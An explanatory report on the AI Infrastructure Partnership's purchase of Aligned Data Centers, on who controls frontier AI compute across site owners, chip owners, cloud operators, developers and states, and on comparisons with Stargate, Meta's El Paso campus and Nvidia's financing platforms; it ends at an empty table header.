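# The AI Infrastructure Partnership and the concentration of frontier AI compute

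## What is the AI Infrastructure Partnership, and what has it bought?

The AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) is an investment vehicle that raises money from technology companies, asset managers and state funds to buy and build data centres for artificial intelligence and the power supplies they need. Four founders launched it in September 2024: BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager; Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor now owned by BlackRock; Microsoft; and MGX, a state-owned investment company in Abu Dhabi. AIP has completed one purchase so far. On 21 July 2026, AIP, MGX and GIP took over Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company with campuses across the Americas, in a deal that valued Aligned at about $40 billion.

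The partnership matters for AI policy because of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The most capable models need a great deal of it, and some proposals for overseeing AI start with the data centers that house the chips. How much influence an investor gains by owning data centers depends on what it owns and on what terms. AIP's partners have published a fair amount about the sums but very little about the terms.

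### Why data centres draw in outside money

An AI data centre is an industrial building full of specialised chips, wired together in racks so that thousands can work on one job. It also needs cooling equipment, a grid connection, substations and backup power. The industry measures a data centre's size by power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chips go out of date within a few years, while land, buildings and grid connections stay useful for decades, so a technology company can buy the chips and leave the building to an investor who wants steady rent.

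Amazon made such a bargain in November 2026, when it agreed to sell control of 13 new "powered shells" to a Blackstone property trust. A powered shell is a building with a power supply in place that the tenant fits out with its own computers. The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) covered the deal, and secwatch.observer's *BXDC 8-K* (2026) summarised the terms in the trust's regulatory filing. The trust takes 75.1% of two campuses, which have a combined capacity of 647 MW and a full value of $5.0 billion, or about $7.7 million per megawatt. Amazon rents the buildings back for 12 years, with options that could extend this to 32. Its rent rises by 2.75% a year, and it pays the running costs. The starting yield is 7.0%, or about $350 million a year on the full value.

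Amazon is a hyperscaler, one of a handful of very large cloud and internet companies (the others here are Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Its credit rating is among the best, yet it chose to sell finished buildings for cash. When AIP launched, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued that the necessary spending "goes beyond what any single company or government can finance", though he was promoting the fund at the time. Amazon's sale shows that a rich tenant may prefer renting to owning, but it does not prove that the company was short of money. A fund like AIP needs such tenants.

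### How the partnership grew

BlackRock (2024) announced the venture on 17 September 2024 as the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership. The founders planned to invest mainly in the United States and otherwise in "U.S. partner countries". BlackRock completed its takeover of GIP two weeks after the announcement. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's MGX to back $30bn BlackRock AI infrastructure fund*, BlackRock runs the fund through GIP, with Microsoft and MGX as general partners. General partners normally make a fund's decisions, while limited partners only contribute money. The partners' own announcements do not use the term "general partner", so this account of who decides relies on the trade press.

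MGX, the least familiar of the four, is a sovereign fund, meaning an investment fund owned by a state. Abu Dhabi's government created it in early 2024 through Mubadala, an older state investor, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, and its chief executive is Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. MGX is also involved in Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners. In June 2026 it raised close to $50 billion from regional and global investors for AI deals, so it now invests outside money alongside Abu Dhabi's.

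The partnership took its present name in March 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined. BlackRock (2025) announced at the same time that GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, and the electricity company NextEra Energy would collaborate on power supply. Bloomberg reporters, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives, pointed out that the grouping was odd because xAI was one of OpenAI's chief rivals, while Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer and a BlackRock executive sat on OpenAI's board. They also noted that the partners had given no details of what each member would commit.

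The Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign fund, joined that June. BlackRock (2025) called it the first "financial anchor investor" from outside the founding group. An anchor investor makes a large early commitment that helps bring in others. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, had joined as a second anchor by October 2025, when the partners announced the Aligned deal. By then, Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, was AIP's chairman and Al Idrissi was its vice chairman. The table lists each member's role as described by the partners or, for the general partners, by the trade press.

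| Party | Role in AIP |
|---|---|
| BlackRock | Founder; its chief executive chairs AIP |
| Global Infrastructure Partners | Founder and manager of the fund; also bought into Aligned in its own name |
| Microsoft | Founder and general partner; provides funding and expertise |
| MGX | Founder and general partner; its chief executive is vice chairman; also bought into Aligned in its own name |
| Nvidia | Technical adviser from 2024, member from March 2025; a "founder" in the October 2025 account |
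| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Member from March 2025, as a technology partner; present status unclear |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Anchor investor from June 2025 |
| Temasek | Anchor investor by October 2025 |
| Cisco | Technology partner by June 2025 |
| GE Vernova, NextEra Energy | Energy collaborators from March 2025 |

At the launch, the partners named four founders and described Nvidia as a source of expertise. In June 2025 they still listed it as a technology partner, alongside xAI and Cisco. Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025), the later announcement of the purchase, says that Nvidia helped establish AIP in September 2024, but gives no reason for the change. Nvidia may have gained a founder's rights in the meantime, or the label may be a courtesy. The earlier documents are the better guide to what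 happened in 2024.

xAI is now SpaceXAI, a part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it is unclear whether its place in AIP moved with it. The partners last listed xAI in October 2025, and they named no individual AIP members when they closed the Aligned deal nine months later. In September 2026, 金融界's *传贝莱德(BLK.US)与IFM接近敲定250亿美元收购Stack亚太数据中心* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report in Chinese, listed Nvidia, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek as investors besides the founders, but not xAI. The list was only brief background in a news story, so it is weak evidence that xAI has left.

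### The Aligned purchase

AIP, MGX and GIP agreed on 15 October 2025 to buy all the equity in Aligned from funds of Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian-owned infrastructure investor, and its co-investors. They expected to close in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval, but closed three weeks after that period ended. AIP, MGX and GIP are the only buyers of record, though some headlines in October 2025 also counted Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI as parties to the deal. Those companies may have an indirect stake in Aligned through whatever they have put into AIP, but the partners have not disclosed the size of any of those contributions.

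Two of Aligned's three buyers, MGX and BlackRock's GIP, are also founders of the third, AIP. MGX holds part of Aligned directly and BlackRock holds part through GIP, and both may hold more through AIP. Without knowing the size of each stake, outsiders cannot work out how much of Aligned ultimately belongs to Abu Dhabi or to BlackRock's clients.

Aligned builds data centres, runs them and rents them to hyperscalers, AI cloud companies and other businesses. Its largest markets include Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas, Phoenix and Salt Lake City, and it has sites in Brazil, Mexico and Chile. At closing, Aligned Data Centers (2026) put the portfolio at 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of "operational and planned capacity". Macquarie (2026) compared this with the two sites and 85 MW that Aligned had in 2018, when Macquarie invested. The comparison overstates the growth in running capacity, since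 the 85 MW was running and an unstated part of the 6.4 GW is not. Aligned has broken ground on a 2 GW campus on an old energy site at Shippingport and a 540 MW campus in northwest Texas. If the total includes both, they make up about two fifths of it.

The same uncertainty makes the price hard to judge. Forty billion dollars for 6.4 GW is $6.25 million per megawatt, less than the Blackstone trust agreed to pay for Amazon's shells, but those shells were finished. When the buyers signed in October 2025, Aligned counted only a little over 5 GW, which puts the price nearer $8 million per megawatt. Because the pipeline grew while the announced valuation stayed the same, price per megawatt is a poor measure of whether the buyers got a bargain.

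*Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* (Dina, 2026) described the purchase as the largest data-centre acquisition on record, while the buyers called it "one of the largest private investments made to date in digital infrastructure". They committed a further $5 billion to expand Aligned's capacity for AI. Andrew Schaap remains chief executive, the headquarters stay in Dallas, and the buyers have promised the company "operational independence".

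### What the numbers imply

The $40 billion is Aligned's enterprise value, which counts the company's debt as well as its shares, so the buyers did not necessarily pay Macquarie that much. The shares are worth the enterprise value minus debt, with an adjustment for cash. Aligned does borrow in its own name, and one credit facility for its American expansion is for $2.58 billion.

AIP's general plan gives some idea of how such a purchase might be financed. Since the launch, the partners have aimed to raise $30 billion of equity from investors and to reach $100 billion in total with borrowing, which implies 70% debt. At the same ratio, buying a $40 billion company would take $12 billion of equity and $28 billion of debt.

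This calculation is an illustration, because none of the partners' announcements gives the actual split between debt and equity. The equity would be $20 billion at 50% debt and $8 billion at 80%. Lenders will accept the higher ratios only if they trust that the rent will be paid, which is one reason long leases to tenants like Amazon matter so much in this business.

AIP's own funds are a little clearer. BlackRock said on its earnings call of 15 January 2026 that the partnership had raised $12.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal* (2026). That was about 42% of the equity target, sixteen months after the launch. The figure is close to the illustrative $12 billion, but this is probably a coincidence, because MGX and GIP also contributed equity and AIP had another six months to raise more before the deal closed. If the extra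 $5 billion is also equity, the three buyers together would need $17 billion on the same assumptions, which is more than AIP had in January. MGX could easily cover such a gap from its new fund of nearly $50 billion, but whether it did is not public.

### A second purchase in doubt

AIP has been trying to make another purchase. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that AIP and the Australian fund manager IFM Investors entered exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy Stack Infrastructure's Asia-Pacific data centres. Stack, which is owned by the American asset manager Blue Owl, has sites in Tokyo, Osaka, Sydney, Melbourne and Johor Bahru in Malaysia. The likely valuation was $20 to $25 billion, according to 金融界, although Blue Owl had first hoped for more than $30 billion. At AIP's target ratio, the purchase would require $6 to $7.5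 billion of equity, part of which IFM would provide.

The price may fall further. On 25 November Bloomberg's sources said the group was considering a lower offer, with a smaller equity portion, because the data-centre business had become more volatile (relayed in Korean by 황, 2026, in *블랙록, 스택 인프라 아·태 데이터센터 인수가 낮추나*). By early December the parties had announced no agreement, and Aligned remained AIP's only known acquisition. Stack also might not fit within the partnership's stated geography. In March 2025 the partners widened their field to the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes Japan and Australia but not Malaysia. Malaysia would have to count as a "U.S. partner country", a phrase the partners have not defined.

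### Open access, on undisclosed terms

At the launch, AIP's founders promised to support "an open architecture and broad ecosystem", with "full access on a non-exclusive basis" for a range of partners and companies. This does not guarantee that a rival of Microsoft or xAI could rent space in an AIP data centre on equal terms. The founders did not specify whether they meant access to buildings, chips or investment opportunities, and "non-exclusive" rules out a monopoly for one member but not priority. In March 2025 the partners repeated "open-architecture" and "non-exclusive" but dropped "full access". Neither of the repeated phrases appears in their two announcements about Aligned, the one asset to which the promise could now apply.

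The partners' announcements omit several facts that would settle what the promise is worth. They do not disclose how votes are divided within AIP or among Aligned's three owners, what each member has contributed, or whether the technology companies in the partnership have any priority when Aligned leases out new capacity. Priority matters most for compute, because first refusal on several gigawatts would be worth much more to a member than its share of the rent. Without it, a member would be an ordinary investor in buildings, with no more claim on the computing inside them than Blackstone's trust has on Amazon's.

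## Who controls the computing power in these data centres, and how few are they?

The buyers of Aligned own land, buildings, cooling and power connections. The chips inside normally belong to another company, and a third company may be using them. Five parties have some control over the AI work in a rented data centre: the site owner, the chip owner, the cloud operator that rents out time on the chips, the frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) and the state where the building stands. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, owns chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models. From what the partners have disclosed, AIP is only a site owner.

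### Five layers of control

In Anthropic's new data centres, a different company handles almost every layer. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it, traces the contracts in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At Lake Mariner, a 378 MW project, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, rents them for ten years, with two five-year extension options, and supplies the space to Anthropic. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, supplies the chips for this and four similar projects. It borrows from investors to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

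The table applies the same layers to Aligned. Aligned's leases are not public, so the last two columns describe what is usual in the business.

| Layer | At Aligned | What it can see | What it can refuse, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Aligned, owned by AIP, MGX and GIP | Power use, heat, who enters the building | A new lease, at once. An existing lease, usually only at expiry or after a default. Power, within minutes, but normally in breach of the lease |
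| Chip owner | Probably hyperscalers, for the most part | Number and type of chips | Further chips, at once. Chips already leased out, usually only after a default |
| Cloud operator | Usually the same hyperscalers | Each customer's identity, chips and hours of use | An account, within minutes, unless the contract requires notice |
| Frontier developer | Not disclosed | Its models, data and code | A training run or a user's access, within minutes |
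| State | The United States; Brazil, Mexico and Chile for sites there | Whatever its laws oblige companies to report | Permits and chip exports, in advance. A running job, only by an order to one of the companies |

SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic shows how quickly a cloud operator can withdraw. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at its Colossus data centres in Memphis. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk later described the deal as a six-month lease, but The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that the filing does not mention a six-month lease.

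Musk had also written on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not mention this right. If SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice anyway, the right would matter only if it let SpaceX act faster. A 90-day notice period is very short compared with Fluidstack's ten-year lease at Lake Mariner.

Owning chips does not always bring this much power. AI XPV Platform exists to hold racks and collect payments, and it has little say over how the racks are used while Anthropic keeps paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, the chip company that guarantees most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. SpaceX has more power over Anthropic because it both owns and runs the chips.

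The state has the widest powers, but it can use them most easily before chips reach a data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that official Nvidia exports to China paused after the United States tightened its rules on one Nvidia chip, the H20. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. The American government has by far the most compute within its jurisdiction. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China.

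### What Aligned's owners can decide

Aligned's main tenants are the hyperscalers. MGX's chief executive, Al Idrissi, told Essaid in *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres* that all of them were customers in October 2025 and that together they supplied more than 80% of the business. He was announcing the purchase, and did not specify whether the figure referred to revenue or megawatts. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore most likely use an Aligned building as a hyperscaler's customer, without contracting directly with Aligned.

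In the same interview Al Idrissi said that Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia bring AIP "the technology expertise and the offtake". Offtake is an energy-finance term for a buyer's commitment to take what a project produces, and here it means demand for data-centre space. The remark suggests that AIP's technology members expect to rent from the companies AIP buys, but it is not evidence that they have signed leases or hold first refusal. If all the hyperscalers are already tenants, Microsoft must be one, so its money in AIP may make it an investor in its own landlord.

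A landlord has little say over what such a tenant does. It can measure how much electricity a hall draws, but it cannot see which model is training there or for whom. It could stop the work only crudely, by cutting off power, cooling or physical access. Unless the tenant had broken the lease, doing so would normally put the landlord in breach and endanger the rent that pays its debts. Lenders have put $3.2 billion into Lake Mariner, relying on Fluidstack's rent, and Aligned borrows too. A cloud operator can suspend one customer and sell the same chips to another the next day, whereas a landlord would have to empty a building before it could replace the tenant.

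The site owner has much more choice before a lease begins. Large sites with power are scarce because each needs a grid connection, permits, equipment and a construction team, all of which take time to secure. Whoever owns one decides which tenant gets it, when and at what rent.

Even the largest chip owners can depend on that decision. Oracle leases its data centres and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also cites an industry estimate that Oracle leased more than 2 GW of data centre capacity in the United States between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. If Aligned gave a new hall to Microsoft instead of Oracle, Oracle and the AI developers that rent its chips would have to wait for another building.

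How much leverage this gives Aligned is debatable. Al Idrissi claimed that only four or five companies in the world can build sites of about a gigawatt. Anthropic and Fluidstack got around that shortage by combining five projects of 168 to 430 MW from several developers, totalling 1.43 GW. A refusal by Aligned would therefore probably delay a big tenant and raise its costs, but not shut it out of the market. However, some of the alternatives share an investor with Aligned. Al Idrissi listed two other data-centre companies, Vantage and Khazna, alongside Aligned in MGX's portfolio.

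### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which convert a mix of chips into a number of Nvidia H100s. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, by the H100's speed, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance also depends on the job, so two stocks with the same total may not be equally useful.

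The ownership shares are estimates, because chip makers do not publish lists of customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. It then counts Google and Amazon as owning all the chips they design for themselves, so the hyperscalers' share of all compute is well above their share of Nvidia's sales.

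Several choices in this method affect the result. Epoch AI counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be months before they run, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China. It also assigns ownership informally, and may credit all of a technology company's compute to that company even where outside investors own part of it. A fund like AIP might therefore not show up in the figures even if it bought chips. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI gave a lower share for the five hyperscalers, about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The two versions differ by a few points, but both show a modest rise.

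At the end of November 2026, the published figures for the hyperscalers' share still ran only to the fourth quarter of 2025, and the stock of computing power has grown a great deal since then. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is more than half of all the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of the new TPUs are going to financing companies such as AI XPV Platform, so the hyperscalers' share could fall even while Google remains central to the supply.

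### Who uses them

The companies that train the leading models only partly overlap with the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. It gives each estimate as a range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

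| Developer | Central estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

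The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank the two with confidence. The central estimates for all five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. On those numbers, the five developers used about 38% of the computing power in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier and more tentative estimate, also put their share below half. Much of the rest goes to smaller AI developers, to image, biology and robotics models, and to the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

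Google's figures show how far ownership and use can diverge inside one company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimates that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were installed and running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

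0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind's share, 46% of the running chips, comes to 1.58 million. Both guesses could be far off, so the table gives a wide range. The remaining chips serve Google products that have little to do with frontier AI and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own almost none of the chips they use, and some of their models run on chips that other companies operate. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own cloud, on compute that may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's rented fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, partly because OpenAI probably cannot switch it to research.

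SpaceX has moved from using its own chips towards renting them out. In 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It also rents capacity to Google. Both customers compete with SpaceXAI. The December 2025 estimates are out of date, particularly for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its reported cloud computing bill for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion.

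### How much compute could Aligned hold?

Aligned describes its size in gigawatts and Epoch AI counts chips, so comparing them takes a conversion. OpenAI offers a way to make one, because it has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives the 1.74 million in the table. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the figure is fairly solid. The density is then:

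1.74 million ÷ 1.9 GW ≈ 0.92 million H100-equivalents per GW

At that density, Aligned's 6.4 GW would hold about 5.9 million, more than the roughly 5 million that Google, the largest owner, had at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI's total is uncertain, the figure for Aligned could range from about 4.2 million to 7.4 million.

Aligned's buildings today must hold well under 5.9 million H100-equivalents, because the 6.4 GW figure includes planned capacity. Construction has only begun at the Shippingport and northwest Texas campuses. If the figure includes them, removing them leaves about 3.9 GW, or 3.5 million H100-equivalents. An unknown part of that is also unbuilt.

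Aligned may also be measuring power differently from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 GW is probably IT power, meaning electricity for the computing equipment alone. Macquarie used a similar measure, "critical capacity", for Aligned's 85 MW in 2018, but neither buyer nor seller has said whether the 6.4 GW includes cooling and other overheads. If it does, less of that power would be available for the computers. Epoch AI allows for a facility to draw between 1.1 and 1.7 times its IT power, which would reduce the 5.9 million to between 3.5 and 5.3 million.

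Not all of the equipment is for AI, either. Hyperscalers and ordinary businesses also use rented data centres for storage, websites and company software, and Aligned has not disclosed how its space divides between these and AI. The number of AI chips would be a poor measure of AIP's power anyway, because the tenants own most of them and decide who may use them.

Newer chips raise the estimate. Nvidia's GB200 delivers 2.53 H100-equivalents for about 2,090 watts of IT power, or 1.21 million per gigawatt. If Aligned were fully built and used only GB200s, it could hold about 7.7 million H100-equivalents, so 5.9 million is a ceiling only for chips like those OpenAI had in 2025.

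## How does the partnership compare with Stargate and other large projects?

AIP bought Aligned, a landlord with many tenants, whereas Stargate began with the needs of a single developer, OpenAI. The difference matters most when a tenant stops paying. Aligned could offer the empty halls to its other customers, but a campus designed for OpenAI depends on rent from one loss-making company, so lenders look for a richer company to guarantee the lease.

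### Stargate's course

President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025. Its partners planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years, with the first equity coming from OpenAI, Oracle, MGX and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. SoftBank managed the finances and OpenAI ran operations, while Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. By September 2025, the companies had planned 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025).

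The joint venture apparently built none of this. In February 2026 The Information reported that it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. The Decoder summarised the story in *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. Three people involved said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over responsibilities and how to structure the venture. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. All three companies declined to comment, so the account of the quarrel relies on anonymous sources, though it is consistent with OpenAI having signed its contracts with one partner at a time.

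"Stargate" has become a label for a group of sites that OpenAI uses and other companies own. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a deal for 4.5 GW across several American sites, and they reportedly share any cost overruns and savings. For a campus in Milam County, Texas, the reported compromise gives OpenAI a long lease and control of the design, while SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy develops and owns the site. OpenAI missed its goal of securing 10 GW through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, and it made further deals with Amazon, Google and the chip makers AMD and Cerebras.

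### What is running

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images and filings to survey the seven American sites in April. Construction was under way at all of them, but only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running. Their combined power capacity should exceed 9 GW by 2029, including cooling and other overheads. According to the partners' announcements, Oracle will own the chips at five sites and SoftBank at the other two.

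Abilene has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of them, or 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI extrapolated that date from how long an earlier building took to go from the same stage of construction to operation, so 618 MW is the safer figure. Even at full size, Abilene would be only about an eighth of the planned American capacity. Epoch AI calculates that it would rank third among known AI data centres by IT power, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and the Amazon campus that serves Anthropic in New Carlisle.

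The other sites are well behind. Milam had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed that site as under construction in September. New Mexico is the largest of the seven sites, and problems with its gas supply could delay it by a year or two, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by ServerNews in July.

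Plans have also changed after construction began. OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe, Abilene's developer, on the adjacent 900 MW site. Evidently, another company can use a site planned for one AI company, at least while demand is strong.

### The Ohio lease

OpenAI made its largest commitment in August 2026, at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. It agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT capacity there for 20 years from SB Energy, which will build, own and run the campus (OpenAI, 2026). The 10 GW figure in headlines refers to the new generating capacity that SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build for the campus. The project follows the same pattern as Stargate, with a SoftBank company building for OpenAI, although OpenAI's announcement does not mention Stargate.

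The lease is a weaker commitment than its size suggests. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The first 800 MW is due in 2028, and construction runs to 2032. The project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. The plan includes 9.2 GW of gas-fired power, but the developer is so far advancing only a first plant of about 2 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

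Nvidia backs this lease with a guarantee of up to $105 billion, covering the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI fails to pay its rent, or becomes insolvent and defaults, the owners try to recover the value of the lease by finding a new tenant or selling the assets. Nvidia then covers any gap between what they recover and a guaranteed minimum, up to the cap. Nvidia may also take over the lease or help to relet the space. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

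Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, whose existing investors include SoftBank and OpenAI itself (Nvidia, 2026). In return for its support, Nvidia gets a campus that will host only Nvidia computing equipment.

### Stargate in Abu Dhabi

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42, one of MGX's founders, leading a group of American partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology.

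Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase will probably go ahead at its current site with added protection, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. In late October the first 200 MW were still only "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

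### Meta's campus and Nvidia's platforms

In July 2026, Meta and BlackRock announced a venture to own a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, that will cost about $14 billion to develop. BlackRock-managed funds will own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%, according to Reuters' *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026). Reuters does not name the funds, so it is unclear whether AIP is involved.

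BlackRock contributes about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta contributes land and unfinished buildings worth $2.3 billion and receives $1 billion back. That leaves Meta with $1.3 billion of the $6.2 billion total, or 21%, close to its stated share. The deal also involves $12.5 billion of debt. Together with the $6.2 billion, this would far exceed the project's cost, so the sums must overlap. Reuters describes the debt as financing part of BlackRock's investment, which suggests that BlackRock is borrowing some of its cash contribution.

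Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* that Meta will manage the construction and the property and be the only tenant. The project carries the debt, so Meta can record its use of the campus as rent instead of capital spending. BlackRock's funds will own four fifths of the El Paso campus but have less say in its daily operations than AIP has at Aligned, which operates its own buildings.

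Investors in AIP's first purchase became owners of data centre sites, and Nvidia's financing initiative of August 2026 might let outside investors own the chips as well. Nvidia wants to set up "platforms" with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia's customers could use the money to finance both chips and data centres (Roytburg, 2026).

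The $500 billion is a target. The partners had signed only memorandums of understanding when they announced it, and everything is subject to final agreements, according to the joint press release published by Brookfield. Nvidia stresses that the figure is neither a single fund nor a commitment to one customer.

The initiative has revived a worry about circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who spend the money on its products, making sales look stronger than the underlying demand. Nvidia says the financial firms will judge each project independently, but it may guarantee part of the equipment's future value, for up to 25% of a deal. *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (Babu and Binnie, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the maximum at $125 billion. The guarantee would give investors less reason to scrutinize Nvidia's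 customers, though they would still carry most of the risk. Sharing the risk this way is an improvement on Nvidia supporting its customers alone, as it had been doing for OpenAI and others.

Nvidia also argues that its chips hold their value, citing a rise in the one-year rental price of an H100 from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But chips were scarce then, so those prices are weak evidence of what lenders could recover in a glut. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which makes new equity more expensive and lenders more cautious about projects that rely on debt. A longer slump could also weaken the guarantors when their tenants are most likely to default.

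### Comparing the sums

The headline figures measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion including chips, or about $26 billion per gigawatt of total power. El Paso's $14 billion for 1 GW is little more than half of that, so it probably leaves out most of the chips. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 3.2 GW project in Georgia will cost the company $30 billion, a figure that probably also leaves out most of the chips. In the table, "committed" means a completed purchase, signed financing or money spent, and capacity is IT power where the source specifies it.

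| Project | Site owner | Chip owner | User | Money announced | Money committed | Capacity running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
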